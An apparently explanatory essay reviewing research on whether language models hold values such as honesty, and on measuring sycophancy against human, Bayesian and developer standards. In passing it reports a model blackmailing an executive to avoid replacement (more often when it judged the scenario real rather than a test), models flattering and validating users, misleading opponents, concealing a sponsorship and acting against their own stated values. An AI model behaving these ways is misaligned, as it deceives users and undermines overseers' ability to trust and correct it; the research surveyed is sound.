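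Under its default assistant character, Gemma's internal scores were higher for benign tasks than for harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt gave it an evil character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underlying all the characters. Yet the direction they found using the assistant character also steered choices under every other prompted character they tested. So Gemma seems to use some of the same machinery to represent what each character favours. This sharing may have limits, since the direction did not transfer to a version of Qwen further trained to be sadistic.

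These results support the idea that preferences depend on the character, but they also show that a character's preferences can have an internal cause. Whether honesty belongs to the language model or to the assistant it plays may not matter much to someone asking about a poem, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know if the model will stay honest when a prompt changes the character.

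### Different goals can produce the same choices

Murthy and colleagues describe their method as related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the goals, or rewards, that could have produced it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In their simplest example, the reward is always zero, so every behaviour is optimal, including the one observed.

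The softmax rule excludes that particular solution, because a speaker with no preferences would choose at random. Other ambiguities remain, and the mushroom game contains an exact one. Suppose one guide has a λ of 0.5 and an optimality of 3. A second guide doesn't value truth at all. She cares only about how well the tourist eats, but believes that each false statement will cost the tourist 2 points at later patches. Her utility is

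helpfulness now − 2 if the statement is false

The first guide's utility is half of this plus a constant, and adding a constant to every option doesn't affect a softmax choice. So if the second guide's optimality is 1.5, the two guides are equally likely to make any given statement. In the worked example with four statements, both say the useful truth "Spotted is +1" 82% of the time and exaggerate with "Spotted is +2" 6% of the time. A third guide who rarely lies because she fears complaints could behave the same way.

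More data from the same game would never distinguish the first two guides, but changing the game could. If both guides learn that the tourist is leaving the forest for good, the second guide no longer expects a false statement to have bad consequences later. She then exaggerates 45% of the time, and 64% of all her statements are false. The guide who values truth for its own sake still makes false statements only 8% of the time. This experiment would be particularly useful because GPT-4 Turbo explained that a wrong fact could mislead tourists in other circumstances.

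### Do weights carry over between tasks?

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fitted weights in three economic games and tested whether each set predicted choices in the other games. In one, two players could contribute to a shared fund. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid a collective loss, and in the third they harvested a shared resource. The equations had weights for the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment, and separate numbers for poor planning and inconsistent choice.

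The researchers gave three language models 24 sets of instructions about what to care about. They then used weights from one game to predict choices in another without refitting. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as assuming the language model would follow its instructions perfectly. This is better evidence of a stable weighting than anything published on λ or ω.

However, the prompts for both games contained the same instructions, so the language models could have carried over a consistent interpretation of "care about the environment" rather than a value they already had. Even this interpretation varied between the games. When the instructions told language models to care only about the environment, the average fitted weight was 0.98 out of 1 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.42 in the game about harvesting.

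Abels and colleagues also tested the language models without any instructions about values. In standard one-off questions about dividing money, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings, but in every game their fitted concern for the partner was close to zero. The weights from the one-off questions also consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in the final round of each game, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

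In the harvesting game, taking too much also reduces a player's own returns, so a selfish player may leave plenty for the partner and the environment. Low weights on other people and nature can therefore accompany outcomes that look considerate, and they do not show that generosity disappears under pressure. The contrast between questions and games is still a reason for caution in research on conversation. A λ estimated from a model's advice to tourists may be a poor guide to how it negotiates, and GPT-4 Turbo did mislead opponents in competitive games.

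### Do stated principles match choices?

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated and revealed preferences. A language model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are its choices in concrete situations. If the two agreed, each would strengthen the other as evidence that the model holds a value. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only weak agreement between the values language models declared and the ones they acted on.

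How well a language model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 language models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one option in both the comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two resulting value rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, because this removed those on which it had no clear preference. When the dilemmas also allowed these answers, many language models used them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

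The eight phrases about Bob's poem don't include "it depends" or a question such as "Do you want honest feedback?" A language model that would normally respond with one of these has to pick a verdict instead, so the fitted weights will make its priorities seem more definite than they are.

The setting matters too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 language models about their attitudes and intentions on a specific task, then had them do it. Within a single conversation, the models' reports correlated with their behaviour at 0.67 on a test of honesty about confidence and 0.47 on a test of conformity. The usual correlation between intentions and behaviour in people is also about 0.47. But on both tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to do the opposite of what it had reported.

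When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, some of the agreement remained for honesty, but it collapsed for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues found that sycophantic behaviour did not reproduce from one conversation to the next. The earlier agreement probably arose because the language model's own answers were in the prompt. A weight meant to describe sycophancy in general may therefore mostly reflect what was in the prompt.

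Language models' explanations of individual choices are also only partly reliable. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the quality that a language model named as most important matched the one with the largest fitted influence 61% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls, but the evidence favoured the fitted weights. In 314 cases of disagreement, removing information about the quality identified by the weights changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the quality the language model had named.

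A language model whose choices depart from its stated principles may still hold the values it describes, since people who sincerely value honesty also tell lies. But because of this gap, the model's description of its values can't confirm a weight fitted to its choices, and where the two conflict, the choices are better evidence.

### What if the language model recognises a test?

A weight could also be stable across experiments but fail to describe how the model behaves outside them. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs by these statements afterwards, so something else may have caused both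 the belief and the behaviour, but the difference is large.

The mushroom game is obviously artificial, since every colour in the forest has a numerical taste score. A language model that recognises it as a test of honesty may be stricter about telling the truth than usual. It could equally be more willing to lie, because no real tourist will eat a bad mushroom. Researchers could check for either effect by putting the same trade-off into messages that look like ordinary requests, then comparing the fitted weights. People also know when they are in an experiment, so a fair comparison would disguise the task for both people and models.

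### If one sentence reverses a weighting, was it a value?

GPT-4 Turbo's λ rose sharply when it was told to be helpful and allowed to lie. If this showed that the model never valued truth and was only following instructions, the same would be true of people, whose weights also shifted with their instructions in both the mushroom and the politeness experiments.

Instructions can change what a choice means without changing anyone's values. An honest person may bluff at poker because everyone expects it, and a novelist doesn't lie by inventing a character. Someone who reads "You are allowed to lie" may conclude that the mushroom game is more like poker than like giving directions. A better test of whether a speaker values truth is whether permission to lie has less effect when the lie could do serious harm, as it should if they do.

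GPT-4's λ was much lower for houses than for mushrooms, even though it had nearly the same permission to lie in both cases. This counts against a single fixed weight, but we would expect it from a speaker who treats lying about a mushroom as a game and lying to someone buying a home as wrong.

Other experiments found fewer limits. When Abels and colleagues told language models to care only about reducing inequality, the average fitted weight in the games was 0.98 out of a possible 1, and it fell to −0.99 when the instruction was to care only about increasing inequality. Any earlier preference for fairness had almost no effect on the weights. The stakes were only tokens, though, so the models may again have been treating an instruction as the rules of a game.

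Instructions don't always work so well. Mahajan and colleagues put each language model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and it consistently did so for the Claude models. They cite earlier work in which prompts improved agreement by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for six. A language model may readily adopt a single goal but be unable to apply a long list of priorities.

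If an instruction changes a weight, that is weak evidence that the language model doesn't hold the value. But it is a good reason to report the weight together with the instructions, because an operator can keep the same instruction in place for every conversation in a product, and the default weighting may then never apply to that product's users.

### Looking inside the network

The most detailed recent evidence about causes concerns sycophancy. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected multiple-choice science questions that each language model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated an incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

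The researchers then copied the language model's internal activity from the run without an opinion into the run with one, a small part at a time. If copying a part restored the correct answer, that part had helped cause the error. They also swapped the letters of two answers in a run where no one expressed an opinion. The model then had a good reason to give a different letter, which helped the researchers distinguish the parts that handle opinions from those that retrieve any answer.

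In Llama, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to influence the result around layer 12, and the answer emerged from layer 17 onwards. A small group of attention heads, which move information between places in the text, carried the opinion in the earlier layers. Switching off these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread across more heads.

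Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the questions were open-ended, when the user objected after a first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user only expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", just four were the same. Several other heads seemed to suppress the original correct answer.

This is strong evidence about the cause of a behaviour, but it doesn't locate a value. The heads carry information about what the user thinks, so switching them off is a bit like stopping someone from hearing a remark. That person can no longer agree with the remark but may be just as eager to please. To find something like a weight, researchers would have to look at how the network weighs the user's opinion against its own answer. The different heads for opinions and doubts also suggest that a single sycophancy score could combine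 several mechanisms. Chen and colleagues studied only agreement about facts, so praise for a bad cake might involve another mechanism.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped a network's internal features into 270 clusters according to when the features became active, then compared normal answers with faulty ones. They report that sycophancy, hallucination, bias and failures to refuse involve different patterns of disruption, and that they could use these patterns to detect and reduce the problems. The pattern for sycophancy could help a developer catch flattery, but it might result from producing a flattering answer rather than cause it. Even if it does cause flattery, it may not represent how much the language model values pleasing people.

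Gilg and colleagues' direction comes closer to a value, because it represents how much Gemma favours an option and controls which option Gemma chooses. It also distinguishes true statements from false ones. However, it controlled choices between tasks, and nobody has shown that it affects how Gemma balances truth against a listener's feelings.

### What would show that the value is an internal cause?

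Researchers could combine these methods with the fitted weights. They would take a language model's ordinary answers about cakes and poems, given without any instruction to be honest or kind, and look for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates answers favouring truth from answers favouring kindness. They would then shift the activity along that direction by different amounts and refit the politeness equations each time. Using ordinary answers is important because Han and colleagues found that the directions for prompted and unprompted values only partly overlap.

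The causal claim would gain support if ω_inf rose and fell steadily with the push while the speaker's optimality stayed about the same. If optimality also changed, the push might only be making the language model more erratic. The model's yes-or-no judgments about which phrases fit which ratings should also stay the same. If a push made the model answer yes when asked whether "amazing" fits a one-star cake, the fitted weights could change even though its values had not.

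If the direction represents how much the language model values truth, it should also affect other conversations. A push towards truth should lower λ in the mushroom game, where nobody's feelings are at stake, and make written feedback more candid. Removing the direction should make the model more likely to say the cake isn't awful, even though it still represents the cake as awful. If the push changed only how often the model said "not amazing", the researchers would have found the cause of a habit of speech rather than a representation of the value.

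## Is human behaviour the right standard?

If researchers found a language model's weight on truth inside its network, and it equalled a typical person's, they would learn something about the model's values, but not whether those values are the right ones. People who played the mushroom guide were willing to lie if it helped the tourist enough. Data about people can't by themselves show whether an assistant should also lie to its users when lying would help them enough.

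Sycophancy is a useful test case because reasonable standards lead to different judgements of it. Developers could aim for a model that behaves as people do, concludes what a rational reasoner would, or follows rules they have written.

### Advice from language models and from people

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice written by people. It studied social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people want to keep up in front of others. GPT-4o labelled each reply for three behaviours. The table shows how often they appeared in replies to 3,027 everyday requests for advice.

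| Behaviour | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Hedges or stays vague instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the user's question | 88% | 60% |

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts. Language models still validated the writer 50 percentage points more often than the top-voted human commenters did, were indirect 57 points more often, and accepted the writer's framing 34 points more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, validated writers about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often.

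Another test used 3,777 statements that contained a doubtful assumption, such as a claim that a partner doesn't care. Language models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. The benchmark measures how far models' behaviour is from a baseline, but these statements had no human replies to provide one. The researchers therefore set the baseline at 50% and left readers free to choose another based on their view of ideal behaviour.

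The human replies aren't an obvious ideal either. In one example, a woman with a baby asked how to be more confident when making friends. A person told her to join a parents' group, while DeepSeek's language model began by saying that her feelings were completely normal. The model's reply counts as more sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that affirmation may help in a case like this. In *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) write that they don't regard the human answers as ground truth, and that Reddit users are strangers whose advice may differ from what people tell their friends. A top-voted comment may also be blunter or wittier than a typical reply.

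A perfect score of zero means that a language model validates users as often as people do, but it may not validate the same users. For example, it could validate users who behaved badly but not those who were grieving.

The researchers trained a small Llama model to favour validating answers where people had validated the user and non-validating answers where they hadn't. On everyday advice, the model's validation rate fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Similar training to make the model question the user's framing had almost no effect.

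*ELEPHANT* also tests consistency. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. On average, language models told both sides they weren't in the wrong in 48% of conflicts, with rates from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) reports that a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, did this less.

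Cheng and colleagues write that people would endorse only one side, whatever their moral norms, but they didn't test this. People who read both stories would probably pick a side, but someone who reads only one, as the language model did, might also side with a narrator who leaves out the worst details. The 48% is a good reason for users to distrust an assistant's verdict on their quarrels, but it doesn't show that people would do better with the same information.

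The rates may not match what users see, either. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that answers from the chat interface differ from answers from the API.

### What observers recognise as flattery

Another kind of human standard uses people as judges instead of advisers. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people in three studies to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. They began with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups:

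- Uncritical Agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and didn't disagree or question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation.

The scale distinguished chatbots told to flatter the user from chatbots told to challenge the user. The first group averaged 4.09 out of 5 in one study and 3.94 in the next, while the second averaged 2.70 and 2.92.

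People objected to only some of the behaviours on the scale. Obsequious chatbots seemed less trustworthy (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), while excited ones seemed more so (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical Agreement had almost no relationship with trust but correlated with perceived empathy (0.34 in both studies). A developer who removed only what observers dislike would get rid of the obsequiousness but keep the agreement, which can do more damage because it's harder to notice.

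The scale also doesn't measure whether agreement is deserved, because it is designed to measure sycophancy without requiring the correct answer. An assistant that supports a user who is right will score higher on Uncritical Agreement than one that invents an objection, so a lower score isn't always better.

Rehani and colleagues then had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three distinguished the two kinds of chatbot, but they rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points apart on excitement, while people rated them only about 0.4 points apart. Automated ratings may be good enough to rank chatbots, but they shouldn't replace human ratings of how a chatbot comes across to people.

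### What a rational reasoner would believe

A model that changes its answer after a user gives an opinion isn't necessarily being sycophantic, because the user may know something it doesn't. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to try to separate sycophancy from sensible learning.

They ask a language model for several probabilities and check whether they fit together. Say that a user wants to know whether her poem will reach the final of a competition, and an editor has praised it. The language model gives the poem a 30% chance before hearing about the editor. It also estimates that 60% of finalists' poems would get such praise, compared with 20% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives

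P(final | praise) = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 56%

The researchers then ask for the updated probability directly, under three conditions. Suppose the language model's answer is 60% when nobody expresses an opinion, 65% when the prompt adds that someone called Sam believes the poem will reach the final, and 80% when the user says "I believe" it will. Sam's opinion is a control, because anyone's opinion might be evidence. The further rise from 65% to 80% is the effect of attributing the opinion to the user instead of Sam.

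Atwell and colleagues measure such changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). In this example, Sam's opinion adds 0.21 and changing Sam to the user adds another 0.77. Across six real language models making forecasts about conversations and judgements about morals and cultural norms, the user effect ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama. An effect of 0.07 would raise a probability of 50% to 52%, and an effect of 1.16 would raise it to 76%.

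The control makes a large difference for some models. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40 in total when the user gave an opinion, but 0.32 of that shift also appeared when the opinion was someone else's. A simple before-and-after test would have counted the full 0.40 as sycophancy.

The other measure is the distance from the Bayesian answer. In the example, the user's opinion increases the error from 4 to 24 percentage points. If the language model had started at 45%, which is too low, the same pressure might have pushed it to exactly 56%. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy generally increased the error when a language model had already moved too far and reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough. They regard the second case as right for the wrong reason.

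However, the 56% doesn't account for the evidence that the user's own opinion may provide. If she is an experienced judge who is twice as likely to predict success for poems that go on to succeed as for poems that don't, a Bayesian would raise the estimate to 72%, and the language model's 80% would be only 8 points too high. If she is confident about everything she writes, 56% is right. The comparison with Sam doesn't solve this problem, because users often know more about their own affairs than a stranger does.

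Bayes' rule can be used to check whether a language model updates its beliefs consistently, but not whether those beliefs are accurate. A model with absurd starting beliefs can still update them perfectly. People also systematically depart from the rule, for example by neglecting how common something is in general, so a model can't match both human behaviour and Bayes' rule in those cases.

Training a model to improve on one measure can leave the wider problem unsolved. When Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers, the user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model favoured the user less but still did not answer independently of other people's opinions.

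### Is sycophancy ordinary updating?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is mostly a fault in the useful ability to revise an answer when new information appears in the conversation. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim in favour of a wrong answer.

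The claim changed the models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, although the user had more influence than a neutral third party. The higher a source's stated record of accuracy, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the source's. We wouldn't expect this if the models were simply sycophantic towards the user.

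Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. But both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness would count towards the score, so the models had little reason to agree with the user in either case. A model could also have learned in training to agree with users and continue to do so even when no user will see the answer.

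The most important finding for choosing a standard is that the model that resisted users more also resisted credible sources more. Claude Opus 5 looks much better than Claude Sonnet 5 if judged only on users' suggestions, which it adopted 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake. A rational reasoner should treat the two kinds of source very differently, and the adoption rates differed by 20 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5.

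The researchers then looked for a common cause in two small open language models. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose 1,000 internal weights in each model and set those weights to zero. The models gave in to users less often, and their general abilities hardly changed. But the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from experts and reference works. A test that rewards a model only for standing firm could therefore encourage stubbornness.

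This argument covers factual claims. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of a user's feelings. Praise raises a further problem for the Bayesian standard. A speaker who has accurately judged a cake to be bad must still decide what to say about it, and Bayes' rule applies to the judgement but not to questions of tact.

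### What developers ask for

Developers address tact more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its assistant to have, which include being exceptionally helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world".

*Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces passages that show how these aims are supposed to fit together. Claude may comfort a grieving person by choosing what to emphasise and framing it with compassion, but it should avoid deception. It should point out things people may not want to hear rather than offer empty validation. The constitution describes this as being "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It also treats deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty if they are given to avoid controversy or placate someone.

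Anthropic's rule is stricter than what people did in the politeness experiment. Those who wanted to be both honest and kind about a terrible poem often said that it "wasn't terrible" or "wasn't bad". These answers are vague at best and are meant to spare the poet's feelings. A language model that reproduced them perfectly would match people but break the rule. In the mushroom game, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed almost no falsehoods. By Anthropic's rule, this was better than the balance people struck, although Liu and colleagues would count it as less human-like.

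OpenAI has also treated flattery as a defect. Rehani and colleagues report that the company withdrew a chatbot update because it had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenAI claimed to minimise sycophancy when it released GPT-5, but they found that the model still validated users seeking everyday advice 44 percentage points more often than people did.

The table applies the different standards to the same three replies.

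| Reply | People's behaviour | Bayes' rule | Anthropic's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wasn't terrible", about a zero-heart poem | Common among people trying to be honest and kind | No verdict on wording | A breach if the aim is to placate |
| "It's normal to feel nervous", to someone who wants to make friends | Unusual, since 22% of human replies validated the user | No verdict on comfort | Acceptable if it's true |
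| "It has an 80% chance", raised from 60% because the poet believes in it | *ELEPHANT* has no measure of this | Too high, unless her belief is good evidence | Empty validation, unless there's a reason for the change |

A developer's written standard doesn't show how its model behaves. Anthropic's own Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, usually concealed the sponsorship in the flight-booking experiments. Developers also have a commercial interest in how much users like their assistants, and Cheng and colleagues cite research in which users often preferred sycophantic ones. Comparing models with people provides a check that developers can't change.

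### Why human conventions matter

The best argument for a human standard is that listeners interpret words by human conventions. An assistant that ignores these conventions can mislead people with statements that are literally true.

Suppose "bad" literally fits poems worth zero hearts or one heart, but people usually soften their verdict on one-heart poems. They call 80% of zero-heart poems bad, but only 20% of one-heart poems. If Bob thinks his poem is equally likely to deserve either rating and then hears "bad", he will be 80% sure it deserves zero. If the poem deserves one heart and an assistant calls it "bad" because the word literally fits, Bob will be left with the wrong belief and probably hurt for no reason.

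Praise has the opposite problem, because Bob discounts it if he suspects that many speakers are only being kind. If an assistant says "amazing" only about three-heart poems, Bob should believe it completely, but he will keep discounting its praise until he learns how it talks.

This argument is convincing about meaning, but it doesn't show that an assistant should copy people's priorities. In the politeness equations, a speaker who cares only about informing Bob still has to work out how he will interpret each phrase. That speaker would avoid calling a one-heart poem "bad" if Bob would take "bad" to mean zero hearts. An assistant therefore needs to know how people will interpret its words, but it can still put much more weight on truth than human speakers do.

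Some human priorities may also be worth copying. Tact often serves a purpose that a simple measure of information misses, such as keeping a beginner interested long enough to improve. People have had a lot of practice at being tactful, and a developer who dismisses their habits as dishonesty may remove something useful without understanding it.

### Why a human average is a poor target

The obvious objection to using human behaviour as the standard is that people tell white lies. The blogger thezvi follows a strict personal code but accepts, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that many good people tell white lies more freely. Few of us would want a doctor or an editor to tell them at work. People's λ in the mushroom game also depended heavily on how the instructions described the guide's job. Researchers who aim for "the human value" therefore first have to decide which job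 an assistant has.

Using human behaviour as the standard also requires deciding which people to copy. In *ELEPHANT*, the people who answered requests for advice were mostly direct, while participants in the politeness experiment often softened their verdicts. A language model that softened everything might therefore look human compared with the experiment's participants but sycophantic compared with the people in *ELEPHANT*. Norms also differ between cultures, and Cheng and colleagues point out that indirectness can be polite in one culture and unclear in another.

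An assistant's position is also unusual. Friends who give advice about a quarrel may know the other person, and may have to live with the consequences of taking sides. Cheng and colleagues argue that this keeps people from validating each other too much, and that nothing similar restrains language models. They also cite evidence that people become less willing to take responsibility and apologise after a language model validates what they did.

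An amount of flattery that is harmless in one friend could be a serious fault in a system that talks to millions of people. If a poet asks five friends about her poem, and each independently has a 50% chance of flattering her, there is a 97% chance that at least one will be candid. If she and her friends all rely on the same assistant to judge the poem, and it flatters poets by default, she may not get a candid answer from anyone.

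### People as a reference point

A more defensible approach is to use human data to find where a language model departs from people, then decide on other grounds whether the departure is good. Language models validate users 50 percentage points more often than people do, which gives developers a reason to examine validation but doesn't show that they should reduce it to the human rate.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible criterion. Under its definition, a reply is sycophantic, rather than just warm or agreeable, only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply epistemically worse. The shift could do this by hiding uncertainty, leaving a doubtful premise unexamined or omitting a relevant alternative.

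On this definition, an assistant shows ordinary kindness if it tells an anxious poet that competitions make many people nervous, but it is sycophantic if it tells her the poem is ready just because she obviously hopes to hear that. The definition also allows an assistant to change its answer when the user supplies good evidence. But applying it requires someone to judge whether a reply has left out too much, and Li and colleagues have tried it on only 48 items so far.

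The right amount of candour also depends on the stakes. A vague compliment about a cake does little harm if the baker only wanted to share it, but more if she is about to open a bakery. Shapira and colleagues likewise leave open how far an assistant should trust a user's confidence or claimed expertise, because this depends on the role people want the assistant to play. A single target for λ or φ would be wrong in many of these situations, even if everyone agreed on the principles.

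People could contribute more useful data as listeners than as speakers. Researchers could give them feedback written by an assistant, ask how many hearts they think the poem deserves, and compare their guesses with the assistant's actual rating. They could also ask whether the feedback hurt and whether the poet wants to keep writing. If an assistant left people better informed than a human critic did, and no more discouraged, it would be an improvement even if its fitted weights were very different from a person's.
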